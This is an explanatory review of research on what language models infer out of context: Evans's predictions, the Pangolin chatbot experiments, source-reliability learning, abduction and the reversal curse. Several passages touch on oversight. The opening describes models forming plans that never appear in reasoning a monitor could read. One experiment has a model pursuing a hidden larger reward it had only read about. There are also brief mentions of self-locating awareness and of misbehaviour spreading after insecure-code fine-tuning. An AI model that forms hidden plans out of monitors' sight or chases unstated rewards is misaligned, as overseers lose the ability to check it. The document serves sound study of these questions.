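# What language models can infer from scattered training data and say about themselves: predictions and results

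## Why next-token training seemed to rule these inferences out

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to produce text. After training, it can answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Since 2023, experiments have tested whether such a model can also infer latent facts, which the training documents jointly imply but none of them states. They have also tested whether a model can describe its own behaviour correctly, even when it learned that behaviour from examples that show it but never mention it.

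At least some researchers thought it unlikely, given how training works, that models could infer latent facts spread across training documents or describe behaviours that later training had given them. Experiments have since shown models doing both, though unreliably.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher whose group ran several of the experiments, described the practical consequences of this question in a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (December 2023). If models are good at filling gaps, a developer who deletes weapon-building instructions from the training data but keeps the science and engineering may find that the model works out the missing part. A model could also form plans that never appear in anything it writes. If models are bad at filling gaps, deleting dangerous text works well, and a monitor who reads a model's written reasoning can catch any new plan as it forms. Evans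 summarized this second possibility in a slogan: no new knowledge without explicit verbal reasoning.

### How training works, and where reasoning can happen

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The training loss measures how badly the model does this:

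L(θ) = − Σ_d Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here θ is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The sum runs over every document d and every position t in that document, x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to that token after reading the earlier ones. A position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Gradient descent takes a small batch of documents at a time, computes which way to move each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves all of them slightly.

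Pretraining is the first and largest stage of next-token training, and it uses a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as example conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. It often uses the same loss as pretraining, but computed only on the assistant's replies. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers according to what people prefer.

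After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model's output depends on them and on the context window, the text it can read while it produces an answer. The model produces each token with a forward pass, a single run through its layers. It can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. This reasoning is text in the context window, so the model can build on it in later passes and people can read it.

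In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion that needs reasoning, but neither the evidence nor the steps appear in the context window. A primer by Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer at once. The right answer is Camilo José Cela, the laureate of 1989. Given room to write, a model can note the birth year first and then look for the laureate. Answering at once, it has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Cela with nothing written down. Each step from one stored fact to another is called a hop, so the question takes two. The model could also have memorised the answer. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure whether it has, so they look for odd combinations that probably nobody has written about.

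*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines out-of-context reasoning as recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time, when the prompt does not directly relate to them. Evans added in the 2023 talk that the conclusion must have a logical or linguistic form. That condition matters because a model can adjust its predictions to fit a pattern without being able to put the pattern into words.

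### The case for the first prediction

In the Nobel example, one document gives Taylor Swift's birth year as 1989, and the loss on it falls when the model assigns a higher probability to "1989" at that point. Another document lists Cela as the 1989 laureate, and the loss there falls when the model assigns a higher probability to "Cela". If no document mentions the two people together, no term in the sum measures whether the model can connect Swift to Cela.

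Generalised, the argument runs like this:

1. Training changes a model's weights only in directions that lower the loss.
2. Every term of the loss scores one token of one document, given the earlier text of that same document.
3. No document states a latent fact, so no term scores a statement of it.
4. Training therefore never directly rewards the model for linking documents and stating what they imply together.
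5. A model does not learn what training does not directly reward.
6. So a model will not infer latent facts from documents scattered across its training data.

A limit on computation strengthens the argument somewhat. A model that answers immediately has only a few forward passes in which to retrieve facts and combine them. Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a chain of a hundred premises one after another at that stage. It would have to combine them during training, but according to the argument, training doesn't reward combining facts. The same problem applies to evidence that comes in many weak pieces. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans gave the example of a biased coin, where a single flip carries almost no information and an observer may need 50 or 100 flips to tell one level of bias from another. He doubted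 that a person who saw one flip a day could do this after a hundred days.

The talk also included a way to test the prediction. One model, M1, is trained on the statements "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", each as a separate document. A second model, M2, is trained on only the first two. If M2 has made the deduction, it should treat "A implies C" much as M1 does, in its answers and in its internal workings. If the first prediction is right, the two models should differ.

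### The case for the second prediction

Most of a model's training text is by people writing about other things, usually before the model existed. Berglund and colleagues point out that pretraining aims to predict the next word in human documents, not to produce accurate statements by the model about itself. Even if the training text includes a great deal about language models in general, that is no particular reason to expect the model to connect the material with itself.

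Fine-tuning comes closer to the model's own conduct, but it supplies conduct without commentary. Imagine a company that fine-tunes a model on two thousand customer-service replies, every one of which happens to end with a question to the customer. The loss rewards ending replies that way. Nowhere in the two thousand examples does anyone ask the assistant about its habits, and nowhere does the assistant mention one. Now a user asks the finished model whether there is anything distinctive about how it closes its messages. The steps to a pessimistic forecast are these:

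1. Pretraining rewards the prediction of text that mostly concerns other people and things, and that cannot mention a behaviour the model has yet to acquire.
2. The fine-tuning examples display the new behaviour and do not describe it.
3. No term of the loss, in either stage, scores a true description of the new behaviour.
4. A model does not learn what training does not directly reward.
5. So when a user asks about the behaviour, the model will answer with whatever its earlier training makes likely, for instance a stock description of a polite AI assistant.

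Reinforcement learning from human feedback complicates this argument because, as Berglund and colleagues noted, it does reward models for accurate statements about themselves. A chatbot that correctly names its maker may well have learned to do so at that stage. But developers can reward only statements they have checked, which excludes statements about a habit the model picks up later from fine-tuning that never mentions it. Berglund and colleagues also thought it unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires from human feedback, since fine-tuning makes up a very small share of the training data.

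### From "not directly rewarded" to "not learned"

Most of the two arguments' claims about training are hard to fault. Their conclusions depend on a disputed inference, that a model does not learn what training does not directly reward.

That reasoning does not hold in general. Models routinely answer questions that were not in their training data and handle sentences that no one has written before. A defender of the two predictions needs a narrower claim, such as that a model extends what it has learned to new cases of the same task but not to a different task. On this view, predicting the result of a coin flip and describing the coin are different tasks.

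Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 flips, and each result appears in a separate document. If the model gives heads a probability p every time, the results add −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p) to the loss. This is 69.3 at p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 61.1 at p = 0.7. Each document contributes its own term to the loss, but the same weights predict all hundred results, so training rewards the model for matching a rate that no single document reveals. It does not reward the model for being able to say "this coin favours heads", because that sentence occurs nowhere in the data and the loss would stay at 61.1 whether or not the model could produce it.

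This narrows the disagreement. The sceptic can grant that a model absorbs the rate and still doubt that it can report the rate, since the weights might hold the pattern in a form that serves prediction and nothing else. Against that, a pretrained model already has a way of talking about biased coins. If fine-tuning happens to store the new pattern by way of the old concept, the words come along at no extra cost. Which of the two happens is a fact about how neural networks store things, and the loss function does not settle it. (On the later evidence, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many of the published cases fine-tuning in effect adds one constant push towards a general concept.)

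The training loss gives no grounds for predicting either that a behaviour will spread beyond the training data or that it won't. Evans commented on a different experiment, in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code led models to misbehave on questions unrelated to code. He agreed with another commenter that six thousand examples of insecure code create no pressure to stop bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary prompts. He would still have expected the model to stay helpful and harmless on those prompts, because experience showed that fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves what a model could do outside the fine-tuning data.

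### A dissent from 2023

In September 2023, before most of the experiments took place, Berglund and colleagues questioned whether a model could learn through pretraining alone that it is a language model, and what kind. They called this self-locating knowledge and explained it with a story about the actor Brad Pitt. Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the article. Similarly, a model could have detailed knowledge of how companies train and test language models and never apply any of it to itself.

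Berglund and colleagues first suggested that self-knowledge might help a model lower its training loss. Suppose the training set includes a research paper on how its compilers built a nearly identical earlier version. The paper might list the sources they left out, or give the dates between which they collected each kind of document. It might also explain that they dropped any document that shares a 2,000-token passage with another. A model that has learned this rule can predict that if the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, its next token will differ from the earlier document's. This would be an exception to the claim that training never directly rewards using one document to predict another. Berglund and colleagues recognized that a model could also learn the pattern slowly from many instances, and might always do so before it learned to use the paper. They then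 constructed a case where learning from instances would not work. If many texts in the data come with a hash (a scrambled code computed from the text), and the program that computes it appears elsewhere in the data, a model can predict the hashes only by using the program.

The other suggestion did not require any reward. As a model's internal picture of the world grows more detailed, it will cover earlier language models, the companies that made them and the hardware they ran on. At some point, Berglund and colleagues argued, it may be simpler for that picture to include the fact that the model is itself such a system than to leave it out. They compared this to science, which rests on predicting observations but accepts theories with unobservable consequences because removing those consequences would make the theories more complicated. They also listed oddities in the training text that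 this fact would explain. The text comes mostly from American online sources of the 2020s, a tiny and skewed sample of everything people have written. Some of it is the output of similar models, which might be unusually easy for a model to predict if it could draw on its own workings.

This argument counts somewhat against the second prediction, but it is about what is possible, and Berglund and colleagues warned that their discussion was speculative and might contain mistakes. They thought that base models at the level of GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, had at best a weak form of such awareness. They were also asking a different question, since a model may know that it is a language model without knowing that it ends every message with a question. Still, they had given reasons for rejecting the step on which both predictions depend, at a time when the evidence was thin, though they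 reported being surprised when their own models passed a simple test of out-of-context reasoning.

### Who expected failure, and how anyone knows

The best evidence that researchers held the first prediction is a remark by Evans. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., June 2024) reported that models could infer an unknown city, the bias of a coin and the definition of an unnamed function from fine-tuning documents that each gave only a little evidence. Evans, one of the paper's seven authors, recalled in the interview a couple of months later that he had informally polled various alignment researchers beforehand on whether this would work. For most of the results, they said it would not, and most of the results had surprised him too.

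Evans's poll is weak evidence of what the field believed. It has no published numbers, so we can't tell how many people he asked, how he worded the question or how confident they were. "Most of the results" means they may have expected some. Evans himself wished for harder evidence that the findings were surprising. A "no" also doesn't show that anyone was reasoning from the training loss.

The data available at the time were another good reason to predict failure. In the December 2023 talk, six months before the results, Evans asked his audience to guess whether a model that had learned "A implies B" and "A" from separate documents would affirm B. He said it was to some extent an open question how well models could do this. The early findings he then presented were mostly discouraging. Performance dropped steeply when a model had to combine two premises, some kinds of inference failed completely,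 and larger models did only modestly better, with a smaller improvement than his group had expected. A researcher who heard this and predicted failure in the spring of 2024 could have been extrapolating from these findings, without any theory of the training objective. The talk is probably the most useful dated document on the subject, and it records doubt about an open question, with nobody claiming that such inferences were impossible.

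Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiments, were more hopeful than the people Evans polled, at least about the tasks they chose. In a post presenting the work, they said they had picked these problems because their intuition was that models could solve them. Basically every task they tried worked, they said, though they had to adjust the difficulty. This is compatible with Evans's surprise, since people run experiments on hunches they are not confident in. Expectations before the results were therefore mixed, even within a small group.

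Nearly all the other recorded opinions date from after the results. One reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, called the findings an important update to their picture of neural networks. On reflection, the reviewer found the result less surprising, because the solution that generalises is also the simpler one, so training would naturally find it. But the reviewer acknowledged that it is easy to call something obvious in hindsight, and wrote "I would not have predicted this". Steven Byrnes went further in a comment under the post by Treutlein and colleagues. He gave an account in which fine-tuning merely connects a new name to a concept the model already has, and wrote that he "now" found the results unsurprising, which suggests that he reached this view only after seeing them.

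These reactions are poor evidence of what either person would have forecast, though both may be sincere and both explanations may be right. Someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a mechanism that leads to it, and would probably have found one for the opposite outcome too. A co-author replied to Byrnes that models were much more reliable at predicting data like their training set than at putting the hidden pattern into words. A forecaster with only Byrnes's account might well have expected models that could predict the data to state the pattern more reliably than they did. Evans argued more generally in the interview that a possible pathway to an ability does not show that models use it, so the success can remain surprising after someone has described the pathway.

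For the second prediction there is not even an informal poll to cite, only a similar popular belief. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps*, a newsletter piece written when Bing's chatbot was a current product, warned readers that questioning a chatbot about itself begins "a creative writing exercise". Its reasoning was close to the argument from the objective. It said that behind the conversation there is only a very sophisticated text-prediction machine, with no coherent personality to explore. Many users would have recognised the invented self-descriptions it warned about. However, the piece gave advice about everyday conversation and did not address whether a model could report a behaviour it had learned through fine-tuning.

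More recent press coverage tends to make narrower claims. Carnegie Mellon University's 2025 news story *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reported research in which chatbots misjudged their own performance. The finding bears only indirectly on the second prediction, because a model can misjudge how well it did on a quiz and still describe its habits correctly. The researchers were also cautious about how widely the finding applied. One of them, Oppenheimer, thought a chatbot might do better with thousands or millions of trials, a guess about the effect of more data that doesn't address the training objective.

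## Chatbots that models had read about but never seen in action

In September 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with one unusual task. A document might state that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, but no document included an example of its answers. They then gave the model a question in English and asked for Pangolin's reply. The prompt did not mention German, so a German reply had to come from the description stored in the model's weights. Wang and colleagues credit this work with introducing out-of-context reasoning.

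Judging by the training objective, the model should be able to recite the description of Pangolin and still answer in English when it plays Pangolin, because the loss does not depend on what it writes in that role.

In the first attempt, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-175B, the largest of the GPT-3 models OpenAI introduced in 2020, on one-sentence descriptions of seven chatbots, each repeated 300 times. They then put 100 questions to each chatbot and averaged the share of correct replies across the seven. The best score was 6%, against 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one of the tasks. Training for five passes through the data gave a lower score than training for one.

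### What rewording changed

In real training text, a fact usually appears in many phrasings. Berglund and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write 300 rewordings of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17% when these rewordings replaced the identical copies.

Another experiment added demonstrations of three further chatbots. For one that answered in French, for instance, the data included both descriptions and 50 sample exchanges. This was meant to teach the model that a description predicts behaviour, which it might then apply to the seven chatbots it had never seen in action. The demonstrations brought GPT-3-175B to 37% when combined with reworded descriptions, but did not help when combined with identical copies. With the demonstrations included, rewording even a tenth of the descriptions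 was enough to beat the untrained model.

Berglund and colleagues left open why rewording matters so much, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer a likely reason. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people, and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five per person, varying in wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Changing the order alone also helped a good deal, as models trained on the same six sentences in five different orders scored 70%, while those trained on five rewordings in a fixed order scored 41%.

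Allen-Zhu and Li then looked for where the models stored the facts. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal activity at a given point in the text. In the models that had seen one biography per person, the probe could hardly ever recover the employer until the word just before the employer's name. These models had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding sequence of birth date, home town and university, so the person's name alone was not enough to retrieve it. In the models trained on varied biographies, the probe could recover nearly every fact as soon as the person's name appeared.

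Something similar may have happened with Pangolin. A model trained on one sentence 300 times can lower its loss by memorising that "German" follows those exact words. But 300 rewordings share little except Pangolin and German, so a direct link between the two helps the model predict all of them. This is a conjecture, because Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could retrieve facts, not whether they could act on them, and their models were far smaller than GPT-3.

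This comparison is a problem for the argument from the objective, whatever the mechanism. Both runs used the same loss function, and neither dataset rewarded the model for behaving like Pangolin, yet the model picked up some of the behaviours from one dataset and none from the other. Someone forecasting only from what the loss rewards would have had no reason to expect a difference.

### Reciting, acting and model size

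Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could state a chatbot's job when asked in an unfamiliar format. Given enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 model did this about as well as possible. Acting on the description was much harder, especially for small models. This difference fits the training objective, at least in part. When a model states Pangolin's job, it produces the kind of text that fine-tuning rewarded. To act as Pangolin, it has to use the description to shape a reply about the weather that contains none of the description's words.

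Smaller models did worse at the chatbots' tasks even when the prompt spelled out the instructions, so some of the improvement with size reflects a general ability to follow instructions. At every size, models did better when the description was in the prompt than when it was only in their training data, and this gap was wider for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 than for the 6.7-billion-weight one.

The averages rose steadily with size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 37% for the largest, but the scores for single jobs were very uneven. These come from the runs with both rewordings and demonstrations:

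| Chatbot | Job in the description | Smallest GPT-3 | GPT-3-6.7B | GPT-3-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 0% | 0% | 10% |
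| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's job is a weak test because the sentence it repeats appears word for word in the descriptions, so a model could pass just by associating the name with the sentence. Nearly all of the smallest model's score comes from Quokka. Without it, that model averages about 2% and the largest about 25%, so size still helps, though the advantage now comes mostly from antonyms and calling codes. Berglund and colleagues found a similar rise with size on a separate set of tasks that were selected automatically.

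GPT-3-175B failed in a different way on Narwhal's task. It scored 10%, while a model that attempted the task but guessed each answer would be right about half the time, so GPT-3-175B was mostly not attempting the task at all. Its average score also ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the format of the prompt.

### When the description sat one document further away

In the experiments so far, the prompt named the chatbot, and one set of documents linked that name to the job. Berglund and colleagues then added documents saying that an invented company called Latent had released Pangolin. They removed Pangolin's name from the prompt and asked how Latent's AI assistant would reply. The model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. No document stated that Latent's assistant speaks German, so this version comes closest to testing the first prediction.

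The best model, the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, scored 9%. Scores were close to zero on nearly everything except German, where GPT-3 models replied correctly to most questions under one prompt format. Berglund and colleagues argued that only out-of-context reasoning could explain this success. The result is still odd, because GPT-3-175B had never answered in German in the easier test, which used a different format. Later work on two-hop questions also found that models struggled to chain facts from separate documents.

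The researchers also used reinforcement learning on a LLaMA model that had been trained on descriptions of Pangolin. They gave it a small reward for positive film reviews and a much larger one for writing in German, but no prompt mentioned the larger reward. After 500 training steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A model trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the larger reward.

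### Which source a model goes by

Real training data contains contradictions, so a model that acts on what it has read also needs a way to choose between conflicting statements. Berglund and colleagues built a dataset about 60 chatbots in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of each chatbot's job. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, each agreeing with one of the two. If TechNews was 90% reliable, these descriptions matched its account 90% of the time and BusinessNews's the other 10%. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B to state the jobs of the other 20 chatbots.

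| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 50% the two outlets were equally reliable, and 60% is close to an even split. The 75% row is more informative. There the model gave the more reliable outlet's answer nearly every time, rather than matching the three-to-one ratio in its data. This is what would happen if it always gave the answer to which it assigned the higher probability.

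This experiment was less demanding than the earlier ones because the model only had to state a chatbot's job. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive. For the 40 chatbots with unattributed descriptions, the loss did reward linking documents, since a model that recalled what TechNews had written could predict the unattributed text better. Nothing in the loss rewarded the model for extending its preference for TechNews to the remaining 20.

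Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied whether such a preference changes what a model learns from later text. (Berglund and colleagues took the phrase "out-of-context" from an early version of this work.) They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string as an alias. For example, a model might be trained to answer "queen" when asked what "xyz" did. Separate documents contained definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were also random strings, so they had no meaning at the start.

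Training had two stages:

1. The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, learned from questions and definitions together. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers to the questions about that alias. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. If one of them said that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about "abc" would be false of Socrates.
2. The model then learned from definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage contained no questions, so nothing in it showed which definitions to believe.

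Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with fresh random strings, and it was larger when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model had memorised both equally well. But it treated the reliably tagged definitions as true more often, even though doing so did not lower the loss in the second stage. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model would learn from later text.

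The effect appeared in Pythia models with about a billion weights or more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found weak versions of it in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier for handwritten digits, so it doesn't depend on pretraining or text. They had no firm explanation but discussed three possible ones.

**Gradient alignment.** Training moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which a document's loss rises fastest. If the model takes a small step of size η on a definition D, the loss on a related question Q changes by roughly

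ΔL_Q ≈ − η ∇L_Q · ∇L_D

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer, even though the question is not in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on them, and found that definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions. The cause of this alignment is less clear. Gradient descent on small batches is known to tend toward weights at which the gradients of different examples agree, and the effect did fade as batches grew. But accuracy also fell across the board with large batches, so the test is inconclusive.

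The model might use selective retrieval, storing definitions in different places according to their tag and learning to fetch only from the place that holds the reliable ones. A probe on the model's activity could not detect which tag an alias had come with. This is evidence against the model checking the tag when it answers, but it might still retrieve definitions from only one place.

The tags may simply have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this interpretation helpful but did not consider it an explanation, because it would not have been enough to predict the result in advance.

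One finding fits none of these neatly. Some second-stage definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Perhaps it had mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag and had learned little about trusting the reliable one. But when the two stages were merged into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

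### From the behaviour back to the name

A model that has read about Pangolin might also recognise it from a few German replies. Reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation is called abduction, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned both on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and a new one called Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which it seemed to have been replying as one of these chatbots, and asked it what its name was and how it behaves.

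After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It already used that name 49% of the time without any replies, so the German replies account for only part of that figure. Matching words would not have produced the rise, because the sample replies were in German while the descriptions only mentioned German. GPT-4o failed to recognise Albatross, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to recognise any of the three chatbots.

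Imran and colleagues also fine-tuned models in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o learned this behaviour faster if it had already been trained on the descriptions, reaching a share of 50% after four rounds instead of seven. After each round, the researchers asked the model trained on the descriptions its name, with neither descriptions nor sample replies in the prompt. Through the fifth round it answered "Axolotl" more often than at the start, and most often after the second. From the sixth round it gave that answer less often than at the start. The researchers could not tell whether the decline was evidence against abduction or the model was forgetting its earlier training.

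They suggest two ways the model might succeed. It could first infer from the replies that the chatbot speaks German, and then infer that the chatbot is Pangolin. Or the descriptions may have given the name and the behaviour such similar internal representations that one activates the other. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies could help distinguish the two explanations, because on their account only the stepwise process could produce the answer.

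### Low scores and familiar jobs

The average score of 17% shows that the models could not dependably follow descriptions in their training data, but it is much weaker evidence that models cannot do this at all. A model that gives the right calling code for most countries, when the prompt contains only the country and the name Aardvark, is probably not guessing. GPT-3 was also about three years old by then, and scores were rising with model size.

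The objection is stronger against the two-document test. The best average there was 9%, most of the successes came from the German task, and changing the prompt format could eliminate them. These results should have only slightly changed the confidence of someone who believed the first prediction.

A separate problem, which Berglund and colleagues listed among their limitations, is that GPT-3 had already met German, antonyms and calling codes many times in pretraining. Fine-tuning only had to attach an existing skill to a new name. This narrows the finding considerably but does not remove it, because the training loss did not reward using the skill under that name. They had a better answer to the concern that their data was almost entirely about chatbots. When they mixed in ordinary web text, accuracy fell only modestly, even with web text at 80% of the total.

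In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) replaced the familiar jobs with new ones. They randomly generated short computer programs from loops, conditions and arithmetic, so that the programs could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They trained the model in two stages, first on the code of some programs with worked examples of what they do, then on only the code of other programs. They then gave it the name of one of these other programs and an input, without the code, and asked for the output. Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 37% of the time, up from zero before training. With either stage alone, it scored at or near zero. Models could sometimes give the output without writing out any steps, though less accurately.

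These programs combined elements familiar to any model trained on code, such as loops and arithmetic, into new procedures. The same two stages also worked for invented grammars, where the model had to produce valid sentences immediately, without written reasoning. As with the chatbots, varied phrasing around the code was essential, and the model performed worse than when the code was in its prompt.

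These results also support part of the sceptic's argument. Cook and colleagues found that training a model to predict an instruction does not by itself teach the model to carry it out. Their models learned this from worked examples of other programs, much as examples of a chatbot answering in French had helped GPT-3.

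## Reversed facts and two-step facts

While working on the chatbot experiments, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to make the seemingly easy inference from B back to A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented people in *The Reversal Curse* and found that nothing the models learned in one direction carried over to the other. A year later, Balesni reported a similar failure on questions that combine two facts.

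Both results fitted the first prediction, but later evidence is mixed on whether either is a general limit of language models. Changes to the training text or method can remove much of the reversal curse, and newer models often combine two or three familiar facts without writing out any intermediate steps, though other failures remain.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a description meant to fit nobody else. Daphne Barrington, for instance, was the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts work both ways. Every fact came in 30 wordings, because rewording had helped the chatbot models, but the rewordings of a one-order fact all kept its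 order. GPT-3-175B then answered new questions about the one-order facts:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly an effect of marking, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

Training could slightly raise the probability of the right name and still leave the score at zero, so the researchers also measured the probability the model gave that name when shown the description. Across four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, they could not detect any difference between the probability of the right name and that of a random one. Neither a dataset more than ten times larger nor a switch to a Llama model helped. Yet models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they are capable of the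 inference.

The same pattern appeared with instructions. Llama models that had read "answer this question with this answer" answered more than 80% of held-out questions correctly. When the instruction put the answer before the question, they answered less than 7% correctly, which was probably chance level.

In a test with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It was right 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent, it named the child 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

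The celebrity test is weaker evidence because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. They suspected that the text seldom mentions the parent before the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

The training objective explains the basic result fairly well. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the loss includes

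− log p(description | name)

and the reverse question depends on p(name | description), which appears nowhere in the loss for that sentence. Berglund and colleagues sketched what this might mean inside the model. An update may change the model's representation of Daphne so that it contains information about the film. It would make sense to change the representation of the film as well, but the update responds only to the prediction at hand and takes no account of later questions.

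The failure is somewhat worse than the training objective alone would lead us to expect. People vary the order of their sentences, so a text collection that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A" too. A model that had learned this pattern from pretraining, or from the 30 facts shown in both orders, would have raised the probability of the reversed sentence. Learning the pattern would have reduced the training loss to some extent, but these models did not apply it to the new facts.

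### What other kinds of training change

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

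Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined why blanks help. In one of its methods, the model reads a fact with a word or name blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and trains on predicting the complete sentence. If the blank hides the name, the model has to produce the name after seeing the description. On the invented celebrities, Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights, reached 45% with this method, and an older model that fills blanks using the text on both sides reached 86%. Ordinary next-token training stayed near zero, even though half the facts in that dataset appeared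 in both orders. When Coda-Forno and colleagues stopped blanking out the names, accuracy on the reversed questions fell to zero under both methods.

They also compared the model's internal activity on a fact and on its reversal. If the model had stored one fact that it could read in either direction, the activity should have looked similar for both. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference in activity between two facts could not tell whether they were reversals of each other or unrelated. Training had apparently added a second entry for the reverse direction, though the test would miss a more complicated connection between the two. This evidence suggests that the remedy improves the score by supplying the missing prediction, which is consistent with the argument from the objective.

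Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence against that reading in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They kept next-token training and added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". For a one-layer model, they proved that training on facts in one order leaves all candidate answers to the reversed question equally likely, and that adding these sentences makes the correct answer the most likely.

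A simplified version with one couple shows why. Suppose training has taught the model that Alice's husband is Bob. Write the model's associations as a table with a row for each answer and a column for each name in the question, in the order Alice, Bob. The unknown x is how strongly "Bob" in a question leads to the answer "Alice":

without the empty sentences: [0, x; 1, 0], with size 1 + |x|

with the empty sentences: [1, x; 1, 1], with size √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

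Size here means the nuclear norm, which is small when a table follows a simple pattern. Among the tables that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The first expression is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse direction. The second is smallest at x = 1, because a table of four equal numbers is simpler than one with a gap. The model therefore learns to predict Alice from Bob, although no training sentence showed that link.

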